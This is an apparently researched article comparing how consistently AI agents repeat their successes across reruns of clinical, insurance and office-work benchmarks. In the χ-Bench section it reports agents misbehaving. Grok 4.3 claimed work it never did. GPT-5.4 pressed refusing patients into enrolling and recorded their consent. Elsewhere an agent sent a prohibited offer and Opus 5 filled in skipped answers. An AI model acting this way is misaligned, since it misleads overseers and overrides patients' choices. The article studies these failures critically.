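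By the same counts, GPT-5.5 has a 76% chance of passing a task on a second run if it passed on the first. If a task and two of its runs are picked at random, GPT-5.5 passes both runs 35% of the time. The 28 tasks it always passed contribute 28 points, and the 21 it passed twice contribute 7, because one in three of their pairs of runs has two passes. Dividing 35% by the single-run pass rate of 46.3% gives 76%. After two passes, the chance of a third is 28/35, or 80%. After a failure, the chance of passing the next run is 21%.

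| Model | Passed 3 times | Passed twice | Passed once | Never passed | Chance of passing again after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 21 | 13 | 38 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 53 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 9 | 16 | 57 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 57 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 61 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 6 | 11 | 16 | 67 | 52% |

The weaker models in this table are also mostly less consistent. When DeepSeek V4-Pro passes a task, it has about a 50% chance of passing it again. Claude Opus 4.7 completed fewer attempts than Opus 4.6, but it had just as many tasks that it passed on every attempt.

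*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures this by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. For GPT-5.5 the ratio is 0.60: 84 of its 139 successes came from tasks it passed every time, and the other 55 from tasks it also failed at least once. A clinician reading a correct plan of the second kind could not tell that a rerun might have gone wrong.

The overall score barely changed between runs, even though 34 individual tasks changed result. The published spread of 1.2 points fits totals of 45, 47 and 47 completed tasks.

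### Small errors over many checkpoints

Task length partly explains why a capable model can be so uneven. If checkpoints are equally hard and failures are independent, GPT-5.5's 46% completion rate corresponds to passing about 89% of the 6.7 checkpoints in an average task (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). Passing 95% of checkpoints would raise completion to 71%. The model would need to pass about 99.2% of checkpoints to complete 95% of tasks, and about 99.7% to complete 95% of tasks in all three runs.

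These figures assume that errors are independent, but one mistake often causes the next. In the adrenal case, a single wrong diagnosis led to two failed checkpoints. Khanal and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, writing that "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

When failures cluster like this, the task score no longer determines the checkpoint score. If every failed run missed exactly one checkpoint, a model that completed 46% of tasks would pass about 92% of its checkpoints. If every failed run missed half of them, it would pass only 73%. Likewise, the checkpoint score needed for 95% task completion would fall somewhere between 97.5% and 99.3%. Developers have to remove independent errors one at a time, whereas preventing the first error in a cascade can rescue the whole run.

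Task length also affects success less evenly than the formula suggests. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 nonclinical tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Clinical chart work involves some of both, so neither pattern necessarily applies to it.

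### What 100 tasks and three runs leave open

With a different sample of 100 consultations, GPT-5.5's pass^3 could be anywhere from 20% to 38%, a range about as wide as the one for its pass@1. The gap between the two scores is 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 24. This estimate is more precise than either score because both scores come from the same tasks.

Another problem is that each task was run only three times. A model that completes a case only 37% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing it three times in a row. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably lucky on some of the 28 tasks it "always" passed, and would probably pass some of the 38 it never passed if it were run more times. Three runs also can't show what would happen over ten or a hundred similar patients.

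Rupawalla's banking tests, which include eight attempts per task, suggest how success is likely to fall over repeated runs. On 25 tasks without further instructions from a user, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a pass^1 of 55%, a pass^2 of 44%, a pass^4 of 36% and a pass^8 of 32%. The score drops quickly at first and then levels off, as the tasks that the model sometimes fails are eliminated and those it completes reliably remain. With only 25 tasks, the 95% interval around the 55% runs from about 40% to 70%.

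Some of the variation may come from PhysicianBench's LLM judge. In *TeleMedBench*, a test of online medical consultations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) regraded the same transcripts and found that the verdict changed 6% to 10% of the time. Two GPT-5.5 runs of the same PhysicianBench task end differently about 23% of the time. The benchmarks use different graders and pass rules, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the judge could account for a noticeable minority of the differing outcomes.

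*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that an agent can place a materially different order on each run and still get the same verdict.

Most clinical benchmarks run each case fewer than three times. TeleMedBench ran each case once, apart from one result based on three trials. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), in which agents audit 750 hospital cases, also runs each case once in its main protocol. Repetition takes a lot of computation when a single task requires dozens of tool calls, and testing twelve models three times on 100 tasks takes 3,600 runs.

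### The gap in newer models, on office work

The most detailed rerun data for the models of late 2026 come from the two office-work benchmarks below. Neither contains clinical tasks, so their scores do not predict how the same models would do with patients, but they do show whether newer models still complete a task in one run and fail it in the next.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) gives an agent a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing its coworkers. The agent completes a task only if it passes every check, as in PhysicianBench. The best of the eleven models, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, completed 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it completed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% all three times (95% interval about 40% to 60%).

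That leaves 34% of tasks with mixed results, the same share as GPT-5.5 had on PhysicianBench. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but the result is evidence that inconsistency doesn't disappear as scores rise. The selection of tasks probably exaggerates the inconsistency somewhat, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. This removed the routine work that every model gets right.

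In one task with mixed results, the agent manages a television station's schedule and has to move an advertiser's show. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. Half of the 32 tasks with mixed results included a failed run in which the agent did something the task prohibited. A successful second run would not undo an action like the early offer, because the agent would already have sent it.

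Inconsistent grading explains little of this variation. When Barres and colleagues had the LLM judge grade 1,057 runs three times each, it returned the same verdict on 98.1% of them.

Models with similar single-run scores can differ widely in consistency. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47% of CoworkerBench runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 50%, but Opus 5.5 passed 24% of tasks on every run, compared with 40% for GPT-6 Astra. Two runs of the same task had the same outcome 69% of the time for Opus 5.5 and 86% of the time for GPT-6 Astra.

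The contrast is sharper with more runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 invented business requests, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. They ran each model 20 times on every task and compared the final database state with the correct one.

| Model | Single-run success (pass@1) | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks passed all 20 times |
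|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on a single run, but Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 in all 20 runs. Opus 5 passed 48% of the tasks in all 20 runs, whereas raising its single-run score to the 20th power would predict almost none.

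The share of tasks a model passed all 20 times is safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 column. Li and colleagues reasonably chose the plug-in estimate for that column because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with 19 or fewer successes and so can't distinguish between weak models. But the plug-in estimate raises GPT-5.4's score from 25.2% to 30.6%. Opus 5's published 47.53% equals the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, so the column may mix the two methods.

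The test is also strict in ways that have little to do with the model's judgment. Li and colleagues count a system error, such as a failed connection to the model's server, as a failed run, and one such error in 20 runs removes a task from the last column. The simulated customer's wording also changes between runs, so the agent does not have exactly the same conversation each time.

GPT-6 Astra has the fewest tasks in the middle column and the most in the "never" column. For an organization deciding what to delegate, that may be more useful than GPT-5.4's higher average, because staff can learn not to give an agent the types of task it always fails. GPT-5.4 succeeds only some of the time on two-thirds of the tasks, and someone would have to check every one of them.

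## Does the same gap appear in other healthcare workflows?

When researchers ran the same cases several times in two other healthcare benchmarks, agents again completed many cases in one run and failed them in another. The gap depended heavily on the kind of work. The best agents repeated most of their successes when checking a file against written rules or querying a database, but they repeated few of their successes when talking to a patient.

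### The work that χ-Bench tests

PhysicianBench covers a doctor's decisions about a patient. Much of the work around those decisions is administrative. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, built 75 tasks from three such jobs, with 25 tasks each:

- **Prior authorization.** American insurers often pay for a scan, drug or operation only if they approved it beforehand. The agent works for the clinic. It looks up what the insurer requires, gathers documents that show the patient needs the treatment, submits the request and handles the reply.
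- **Utilization review.** The agent works for the insurer and decides whether a request meets the policy. It plays several members of staff in turn, such as the nurse who checks the request and the physician who reviews cases the nurse cannot approve.
- **Care management.** The agent is a nurse who phones a high-risk patient, such as someone just home from the hospital. It asks for consent to enroll the patient in a support program, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

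The agent works in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications, with 87 tools and 50 invented patients. Its instructions contain little more than its role, the case and some ground rules. The procedures are in a handbook of 1,290 documents, which the researchers developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine, and the agent has to find the relevant pages itself.

Handoffs between roles are irreversible, so an agent playing the nurse cannot correct the nurse's notes after sending a case to the physician reviewer. A run passes only if it satisfies two graders, with no partial credit. Software checks the final state of the simulator, including whether the case reached the correct status and the required letters went out. An LLM judge then checks the reasoning against a rubric.

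Claude Opus 4.7 generated the cases. A person then worked through each one in the simulator to establish the correct path, which clinicians reviewed. A healthcare worker who had no part in building the benchmark attempted 15 of the tasks and completed 13, including all five from prior authorization. One person's 15 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate (95% interval about 60% to 98%), but they show that someone who knows the work can do the tasks.

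### Scores on one run and on all three

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness in spring 2026, running each three times on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scored highest, with 28.0% on a single run (pass@1) and 18.7% on all three runs (pass^3). GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 20.9% and 9.3%. The table gives both percentages for the four highest-scoring agents.

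| Agent | All tasks: pass@1 / pass^3 | Prior authorization | Utilization review | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 / 18.7 | 18.7 / 12.0 | 41.3 / 40.0 | 24.0 / 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 / 12.0 | 24.0 / 20.0 | 34.7 / 16.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4 / 10.7 | 24.0 / 16.0 | 17.3 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9 / 9.3 | 29.3 / 16.0 | 32.0 / 12.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 |

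Two-thirds of Opus 4.6's successes came from tasks it passed every time. For GPT-5.5 the share was 45%, compared with 60% on PhysicianBench. The order of these four agents could easily be due to chance. With 75 tasks, the 95% interval for the single-run score runs from about 20% to 37% for Opus 4.6 and from about 13% to 29% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 led PhysicianBench by a wide margin. Its lower rank here comes entirely from care management, where it completed 1 of 75 attempts. On the other two jobs it averaged 31%, about the same as Opus 4.6. The harness also mattered. Opus 4.7 scored 24.4% in Claude Code but 17.3% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and its pass^3 fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

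Seventeen of the 75 tasks defeated every agent in every run, which means 90 failures per task. Nine of them are prior authorization requests.

### Why some successes repeat and others don't

On utilization review, Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same on a single run (41.3%) as it did when a task had to be passed on all three runs (40.0%). On care management, Opus 4.7 scored 32.0% on a single run and solved 64.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 8.0% all three times. The calculation used for PhysicianBench also shows how many of the 25 tasks each model passed three times, twice, once or never.

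| Model and job | Passed 3 times | Passed twice | Passed once | Never passed | Chance of passing again after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, utilization review | 10 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 97% |
| Opus 4.6, care management | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 39% |
| Opus 4.7, utilization review | 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 62% |
| Opus 4.7, care management | 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 42% |

A utilization review case consists of a file and a set of written rules. In one example, a doctor has requested an overnight sleep study for a 52-year-old man with daytime sleepiness, and the insurer's policy has nine criteria. One requires symptoms for at least 30 days, and his notes describe 18 months. Another requires a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness questionnaire, and he scored 14. The file and the rules are the same in every run, so a model is likely to repeat both its correct answers and its misreadings. Repeated misreadings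 may be why Opus 4.6 failed 14 of the 25 cases in all three runs.

In a care management case, the agent talks with a patient played by another language model, which follows a hidden list of conditions for agreeing to enroll. One patient is a 76-year-old retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder who refuses at first. She agrees only if the agent meets five conditions, such as checking that she can talk privately and asking permission before mentioning trauma. The agent must also avoid seven listed mistakes, such as starting a depression questionnaire too early. A single badly timed question can therefore decide the outcome, and the agent words its questions differently each time.

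Comparing the two rows exaggerates the effect of the job because the model also changes, and Opus 4.6, unlike Opus 4.7, was unusually consistent on utilization review. But the same difference between jobs appears across all 30 agents. In both utilization review and prior authorization, about half of all successful runs came from tasks that the agent passed every time. In care management, 9 of 147 successful runs (6%) did.

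Some of the variation in care management comes from the test itself. The simulated patient words its replies differently in each run, whereas PhysicianBench has no patient to talk to. The LLM judge was also less consistent. Its three votes on each rubric item were split on 9.6% of items in care management, compared with 5.2% in utilization review. But real patients also vary from one call to the next, so a low pass^3 on this job still suggests that an agent would be unreliable in practice.

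Opus 4.7's high single-run score on care management may also be due to the same model playing the patients and judging the transcripts, which could help it guess what the patients and the judge respond to. The researchers had a different judge regrade three agents, but Opus 4.7 was not one of them.

### Cases where the agent should ask for more information

Agents did much worse when the file was incomplete. In one prior authorization case, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan to see how far the disease has spread. The insurer requires four documents. The biopsy report exists but is missing from the request, and nobody has written the required statement of how the scan would affect his treatment. The agent has to attach the report and ask the doctor for the statement.

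The 30 agents had an average success rate of 37.8% on the eight prior authorization tasks that ended in a straightforward submission. Their average was 1.6% on the 12 tasks that required identifying and obtaining missing documents, and 2.2% on the five in which the record did not yet support a request. The sample included three tasks of these last two kinds, and the healthcare worker completed all three.

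Utilization review shows a similar pattern. Agents completed about 31% of attempts when the correct decision was to approve the request, 17% when it was to deny it, and only 3% when it was to put the case on hold and request more information.

In Chen and colleagues' results, agents completed more than half of their attempts at utilization review cases that begin with a call between the insurer's reviewer and the patient's doctor, a higher rate than at any other starting point. This is although the paper describes these cases as the hardest type because the agent has to argue its position live. By the time of the call, other reviewers have already gathered the evidence and reached a preliminary decision, so the agent has less left to find.

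### Twenty-five cases in one session

To imitate the queue of cases that staff work through, the researchers loaded all 25 cases of one job into a single session and told the agent to finish them in any order. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 together averaged 3.8%, compared with 20.9% and 24.4%, respectively, when each case had its own session. GPT-5.5 fell from 32.0% to 2.7% on utilization review, and Opus 4.7 fell by the same amount on care management.

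The agents started most cases but finished few. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at the same time. On utilization review and care management, the agents reached a final decision or care plan in only three to eight of the 25 cases per session. On prior authorization, neither agent submitted any requests. Both still scored 8.0% on that job, presumably because not submitting was the correct outcome in some cases.

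A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) did not help. GPT-5.5's window filled up during prior authorization, and Codex had to condense the earlier part of the session four to six times. Opus 4.7 never filled its million-token window but finished about as few cases. It made 280 to 507 tool calls per session, or roughly 11 to 20 per case, compared with an average of 68 steps when it had only one case. A hospital could avoid most of this problem by starting a new session for each patient.

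### A clinic's agent and an insurer's agent on the same case

In another experiment, one copy of GPT-5.5 acted for the clinic and another for the insurer on 23 prior authorization cases. They exchanged information only through the simulator's tools, and a case passed only if every check on both sides passed. The clinic's agent completed 30.4% of these cases when it worked alone, but the pair completed none.

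In 18 cases the physician reviewer's decision was never finished. Five cases required a call between the two sides' doctors, and no agent requested one. Some decline from the solo rates was inevitable because both agents have to succeed. If each succeeded independently at its solo rate, the pair would complete about 10% of cases (0.304 × 0.32), or two of the 23. The pairs completed none, which is not far below two, so the experiment is weak evidence that pairing agents creates additional difficulties. It does show that an automated clinic dealing with an automated insurer would leave most patients waiting for a decision.

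### What the handbook contributed

The researchers also removed parts of the handbook and reran GPT-5.5 on every task. Without the chapters on how to do each job, its score on utilization review fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing only the library of medical policies made almost no difference.

On prior authorization, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with no handbook than with either half of it. Chen and colleagues explain that an agent with part of the handbook keeps checking requirements and declines to submit when it is uncertain, whereas an agent without one submits the request, and the graders accept it. On care management, GPT-5.5's score was already too close to zero for the experiment to show an effect.

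On average, agents opened only 29% of the policies that the correct path for a case relied on. Across 30 agents, those that read more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.77), although stronger models may simply do both. Within care management, successful runs had opened 82% of the relevant policies and failed runs 63%, so reading the right policies helped but was far from sufficient. Giving agents worked examples of successful cases did not help, with scores changing by between −3.5 and +1.0 points in six comparisons.

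### How the runs failed

Chen and colleagues sorted all 5,886 failed runs by cause, using fixed rules for the obvious cases and a language model for the rest. In 35% of the failures, the agent had the relevant facts but drew the wrong medical or procedural conclusion. In 23%, it left out a required step. In 16%, it ran out of time, got stuck in a loop or gave up. It misread the text of a policy in 13% and made faulty tool calls in 11%. Invented facts and crashes in the test software accounted for about 1% each. These percentages combine strong and weak agents, and most of the faulty tool calls came from a single harness that stops the run after one malformed request.

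Some agents described work they had not done. In one utilization review case about cataract surgery, Grok 4.3 made no tool calls but wrote that it had routed the request, completed the nurse's review and gotten a physician's approval. In a request for shoulder surgery, the same model had all the information it needed but saved an empty form and recommended filling it in as a next step.

The most troubling failures occurred on care management calls. In 337 runs, about one in six of the failures on that job, the patient refused to enroll and the agent kept rephrasing the offer until the patient agreed. One patient with kidney failure and diabetes told GPT-5.4 that he was doing fine and that every program adds paperwork. The agent offered a narrower program and then a different schedule until he accepted, and it recorded his enrollment and consent.

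The scoring rule makes this problem worse. Fifteen of the 25 simulated patients refuse at first, and a run with one of them passes only if the patient eventually agrees after respectful treatment. According to the researchers' own analysis of the GPT-5.4 call, the handbook required the agent to treat the first clear refusal as final, offer written information and close the case. An agent that did so would have failed the task. The low scores on this job therefore include some runs in which the agent did what a careful nurse should do, and training a model to score well could teach it to keep pressing patients who have refused.

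Some agents persuaded a patient to enroll by legitimate means. Opus 4.6 phoned a woman with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease, who refused at first. It explained what the program could and could not do and promised not to contact her daughter. She enrolled, then told it that she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost.

### Questions about a whole hospital's records

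The best agents were more consistent when the task was to find an answer in a database. In *EHR-Complex*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a set of 3,915 questions about MIMIC-IV, a research database with the de-identified records of 365,000 patients at a Boston hospital. The agent writes database queries or short programs, sees the results, and may try up to 50 times before giving its answer, which must match the verified one exactly.

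Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored highest of the 12 models in the main comparison, at 62%. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort reached 65% in a separate run that the researchers used to check the questions. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

The researchers then ran nine models four times each on a sample of 783 questions at temperature 0. Qwen3.5-397B answered 62.3% correctly on a single run, 54.4% in three out of three runs and 52.7% in four out of four. Its three-run score was 87% of its single-run score, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench. Weaker models were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 answered 44.7% correctly on a single run and 26.8% in all four, while GPT-4o went from 28.7% to 12.2%.

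Qiao and colleagues stress that nearly all the models fall below 50% when they must succeed four times in a row. Five of the nine were already below 50% on a single run, so this is weaker evidence about consistency than it seems. The comparison between question types is more informative. For questions about one patient, Qwen3.5-397B scored 88.1% on a single run and 79.5% when it had to succeed four times in a row. For questions about groups of patients, the scores were 41.2% and 30.8%.

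Questions about groups of patients are harder because a small misreading changes who is in the group, and the query still runs without an error. One question asked how many patients had a certain bowel condition and a kidney test at their first hospitalization, and then any microbiology test at their second. The agent started from each patient's first admission that met the conditions, which was not always their first admission. It counted 771 patients instead of 250, and a hospital manager would have no obvious reason to doubt that number.

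### Benchmarks that don't measure repetition

Other recent healthcare benchmarks test long workflows but don't show whether an agent could complete the same case again. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built PhysAssistBench from MIMIC-IV records, with 324 sessions in English and Chinese. Each session has four requests from a doctor, which become vaguer as it goes on. A doctor may begin by asking for a specific lab value and end with a phrase like "given all this". The assistant has to work out what that refers to, question the patient or place an order. An LLM judge scores each reply by the share of rubric items it meets.

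A session passes only if all four replies reach a threshold of either 60% or 75% of the items, which is more lenient than PhysicianBench's all-or-nothing rule. Du and colleagues call the session score a reliability measure. It captures whether an assistant can get through a whole conversation without a weak reply, but it does not involve running the same conversation again. They conclude that leading models are not yet reliable enough to assist physicians in this way.

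*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses cases from medical journals to test models on a patient's path through a simulated hospital. The model plays the triage nurse and then the specialist, who questions the patient, orders tests, interprets the results and settles on a diagnosis and treatment. If the results are inconclusive, the patient goes back for more tests, so an early choice can change the rest of the visit. The researchers scored whether the model completed the whole pathway and reached the right diagnosis, how well it reasoned and kept records, and how ethically it treated the patient. GPT-5 did best on diagnosis and completion. Many other models invented details as the visit grew longer, or concentrated on the immediate step and lost track of the overall workup. The "k" in one score's name is the number of diagnoses the model may list, not the number of runs.

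*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research published in June 2026 and expanded in October, tests the most recent models. It gives agents 75 tasks in nine categories, including correcting X-ray reports, finding tumor tissue on pathology slides, checking a hospital database for errors and building models that predict patients' outcomes. The agent receives raw data and brief instructions and has to choose its own method. Each task is graded pass or fail.

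Claude Opus 5.5 did best and completed 43 of the 75 tasks (57.3%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 each. In the June version, which had 54 tasks, GPT-5.5 had led with about 42%. The average hides large differences between categories:

- On the 11 tasks that required a prediction model, GPT-6 Astra passed all 11, and every agent passed at least seven.
- On finding tumor areas in pathology slides, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 passed nine of ten.
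- On CT scans, the best agents passed three of ten, and on MRI scans two of ten.
- On finding errors in a database of more than 800,000 rows, Opus 5.5 passed four of eight, the best result.

One result suggests that newer models would handle a queue of cases better than the models in χ-Bench did. The researchers gave agents 51 calculations on patient records, once split into five tasks and once combined into one. Opus 5.5 got all 51 right both ways, dividing the combined task among four copies of itself. Opus 5 got 48 right when the calculations were split but only 27 when they were combined, because in the combined task it skipped 24 and filled in the most common answer from the example data. These calculations are easier to divide than insurance cases because none involves an irreversible step or a conversation.

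Liu, Zhang and colleagues scored one attempt per task. With 75 tasks, Opus 5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

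## Given an identical case, do a model's advice and orders stay the same?

A pass rate shows how often a model's runs met a standard, but not whether they gave the same advice. Two failed runs can recommend different treatments, and a doctor who asked the same question on two different days would see that difference. Several research groups have therefore compared the recommendations themselves, and one has compared the orders that agents place.

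### Yes-or-no decisions in the hospital

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases in which guidelines offer limited direction and doctors often disagree. In one, a man with heart failure has a hemoglobin level of 6.9 g/dL, just below the usual transfusion threshold of 7, but the fluid from a transfusion could make his heart failure worse. In another, doctors have recently cauterized a woman's bleeding ulcer, and she is eager to go home. Her doctor must decide whether to restart apixaban, a blood thinner that protects her from strokes but could make the ulcer bleed again. The other two cases ask whether to discharge a man whose kidney test has worsened slightly, and whether to give a short-acting blood thinner ("bridging") while a patient stops apixaban for a procedure.

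In March and April 2025, the researchers gave each case to six products five times, using the same wording in a new session each time. Five were general models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, and the sixth was OpenEvidence, a medical tool. In the worst cases, a product changed its recommendation in two of the five sessions.

Of the 24 combinations of product and case, 12 produced the same yes-or-no recommendation all five times, six split four to one, and six split three to two, the most even split possible with five answers. So 18 of the 120 answers (15%) differed from the majority answer for the same product and case. Two sessions picked at random for the same product and case would give the same recommendation 75% of the time.

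Answers varied much more for some products and cases than for others. Grok 3 split three to two on three of the four cases, while OpenEvidence never changed its recommendation. The discharge question produced only two stray answers in 30. The researchers counted "I would lean toward" the same as "I would definitely", so some reversals may be small shifts in a hedged answer. Even so, no product explicitly pointed out that the case was uncertain.

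A larger study of newer models found much less variation. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, assembled 50 ethical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favor different values. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency. The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times at temperature 1 and measured how evenly the ten answers split, using binary entropy:

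H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers in which the model chose the first option. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.47 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split five to five.

Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning all ten answers agreed in more than half of the cases. For six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, entropy was also zero at the 75th percentile. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The 25 physicians who answered the same questions disagreed more, with a median entropy of 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7.

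### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference is because the 40% is a maximum and the zero is a median, so both could describe the same model. In Landon and colleagues' data, OpenEvidence and OpenAI's o1 also have a median entropy of zero across the four cases. But the other four products do not, so a real difference remains.

One possible explanation is that newer models give the same answer more consistently. Landon and colleagues tested products available in early 2025, whereas Chandak and colleagues included models from the end of that year.

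The two studies also worded their cases differently. Landon and colleagues described each patient in one to four clipped sentences, as a busy doctor might, and asked what the model would do and why. Chandak and colleagues wrote fuller cases that state the patient's wishes, make the decision hard to postpone, and spell out both options. When a case leaves out facts, a model could fill them in differently each time. Landon and colleagues suggest that a more detailed clinical context might have reduced the variation they saw.

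Chandak and colleagues tested some effects of wording on three models. Rerunning the original text changed the decision 3% of the time. Rephrasing the sentences that carried the ethical conflict changed it less than 9% of the time, even when every word was different. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed it 23% of the time. In a separate test, when they removed the instruction to choose an option, about 99% of answers still recommended one. These results make it unlikely that phrasing alone explains the gap between the studies. They don't show what happens when a doctor leaves facts out, because every version kept the full case.

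The closeness of the decision is the least useful explanation for the variation, at least when measured by how much doctors disagree. Both teams chose cases that divide doctors, but Chandak and colleagues found almost no relationship between how evenly the physicians split on a case and how much a model's answers varied (an average correlation of −0.005). Each doctor on a panel of 25 has their own priorities, whereas ten runs of one model share the same ones. A model's consistency should depend on how close the two options are for the model itself, which neither study could measure in advance. Running Landon and colleagues' four cases on current models would show how much of the variation came from the models' age.

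Consistent advice on a disputed question also has a drawback. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gives to four values, including patient autonomy. Four of the 12 models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. A patient who disagrees with one doctor's priorities can ask another, but a second session with one of these models would usually produce the same answer. A hospital's choice of model would therefore determine the advice given in many such dilemmas.

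### Same conditions and different conditions

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software recommends measuring both repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement between measurements taken under different conditions that the tester specifies in advance, such as different users or equipment. A doctor who asks a question twice in the same words needs repeatability, and two doctors who phrase it differently also need reproducibility.

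Landon and colleagues measured only repeatability, as does pass^3 on PhysicianBench. Chandak and colleagues measured both repeatability and reproducibility. The 3% of decisions that changed on a plain rerun show a lack of repeatability, and the somewhat larger share that changed after rephrasing also reflects a lack of reproducibility.

Shyr and colleagues applied the same distinction to diagnosis, measuring repeatability across identical runs and reproducibility across different styles of prompt. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Their repeatability score is the average similarity between pairs of answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

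On this measure, the smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2-1B, gave the most similar answers across prompts. The researchers suggest that its limited capacity may make it less sensitive to wording. Its consistency is not a good reason to prefer it for diagnosis. Two answers may also score as similar when one recommends restarting a blood thinner and the other advises against it, because they may share most of their vocabulary and reasoning. The other two studies counted decisions, which is cruder but more closely reflects what happens to the patient.

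### The worst of several answers

Long answers rarely reduce to yes or no, so OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades replies against physicians' rubrics, uses a measure called worst-at-k. For each conversation, the tester takes k answers from the same model and keeps only the lowest score, then averages these scores over all conversations. If a model has produced n answers, with scores sorted from the lowest, s₁, to the highest, sₙ, the expected lowest score among k of them is:

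worst-at-k = Σ_i s_i × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Here C counts combinations, as in the formulas for pass^k. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, scoring 0.8 nine times and 0.2 once. Its average is 0.74. Its worst-at-5 is 0.5, because half of all groups of five include the 0.2 answer, and its worst-at-10 is 0.2. If each answer is scored only as pass or fail, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on HealthBench, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When o3 answered each conversation 16 times, its worst-case score was about a third lower than its average, or roughly 0.40. Both models date from 2025 or earlier.

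*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure on 60 clinical questions, with ten answers from each of six models. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scored about a third lower on the worst of ten answers than on a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for small values of k and about 0.4 on the worst of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two-thirds of their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 on the worst of ten, but it scored no higher than 0.37 on any of the full benchmark's 30 criteria, so its result reflects generally low scores more than inconsistency.

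Every model's scores fell, but there are two reasons to distrust the ranking. Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, employs several of the researchers, including the first author, and DeepSeek-R1 was both a grader and one of the models tested.

Worst-at-k can only fall or stay level as k grows, and it reflects the judge's harshest grading as well as the model's weakest answer. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the treatment changed. With partial credit, an answer that recommends the right drug can still lose points for omitting the follow-up visit.

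### Consistent and wrong

In all five sessions of Landon and colleagues' discharge case, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised keeping the patient in the hospital and consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. The patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen overnight from 1.6 to 1.85 mg/dL. The international KDIGO criteria require a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline. His rise of 0.25 mg/dL met neither criterion, though a cautious doctor might still keep him another day.

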